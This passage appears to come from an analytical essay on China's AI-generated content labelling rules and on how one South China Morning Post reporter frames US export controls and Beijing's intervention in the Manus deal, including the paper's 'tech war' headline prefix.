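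The labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require two kinds of label on AI-generated content, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Explicit labels are words, sounds or symbols that users can notice, while implicit labels are placed in the metadata, which is hidden information stored with the file. Social media platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists four issuing bodies, including the CAC, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

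Officials present labelling as a way to make content traceable. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises a February 2026 article in which the CAC official Yu Yonghe says the labels help establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. This information helps users spot fake videos, but it could also help the authorities find people who make satirical ones.

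Coverage that includes outside experts can show how such rules changed between draft and final version. Teng (2023), reporting on the interim measures for the news agency AFP, noted that an earlier draft had proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version replaced these with warnings or suspension, with heavier penalties only for breaking other laws, a retreat that readers of the official announcement alone would have missed. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told AFP that some of the strictest controls had given way to the aim of promoting development.

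### How the two governments appear

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), leaders in both countries regard semiconductors and AI as critical to economic competitiveness, national security and global leadership. Chen includes little of this in the openings of the two main reports on state intervention. The opening of the Ascend report gives the rivalry between the countries as background but not Washington's security case, and the opening of the Manus analysis doesn't give the NDRC's reasons. The platform-fines report does explain what the companies had done wrong, but Chen could draw on a regulator's published findings for it.

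The reports are more specific about who is harmed. In the Ascend report, it is technology companies around the world, which may lose the freedom to buy from both sides. In the Manus analysis, it is Meta and Manus. In both, analysts describe the trouble a government is causing. The criticism of Washington is broader because it concerns the division of the whole industry, but Washington's policy was also broader. Washington was trying to influence what chips anyone could use, while Beijing was undoing one deal.

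The "tech war" label in the headline of Chen's Ascend report is the newspaper's, so it isn't good evidence that Chen sees US policy as an attack. Pan's *Huawei races to fill void left by Nvidia in China* has the same prefix, and the South China Morning Post's *Tech War* section has even listed a story about ByteDance's giveaways to attract app users. The Manus headline lacks the prefix, probably because the paper had started using it less often, not because it kept "war" for US actions. None of the headlines in Feng's feed from March to early May 2026 uses it, including one about a US threat against Chinese AI companies. The text of the Ascend report, where the wording is more likely to be Chen's own, uses the milder terms "tech rivalry" and "tech divide".
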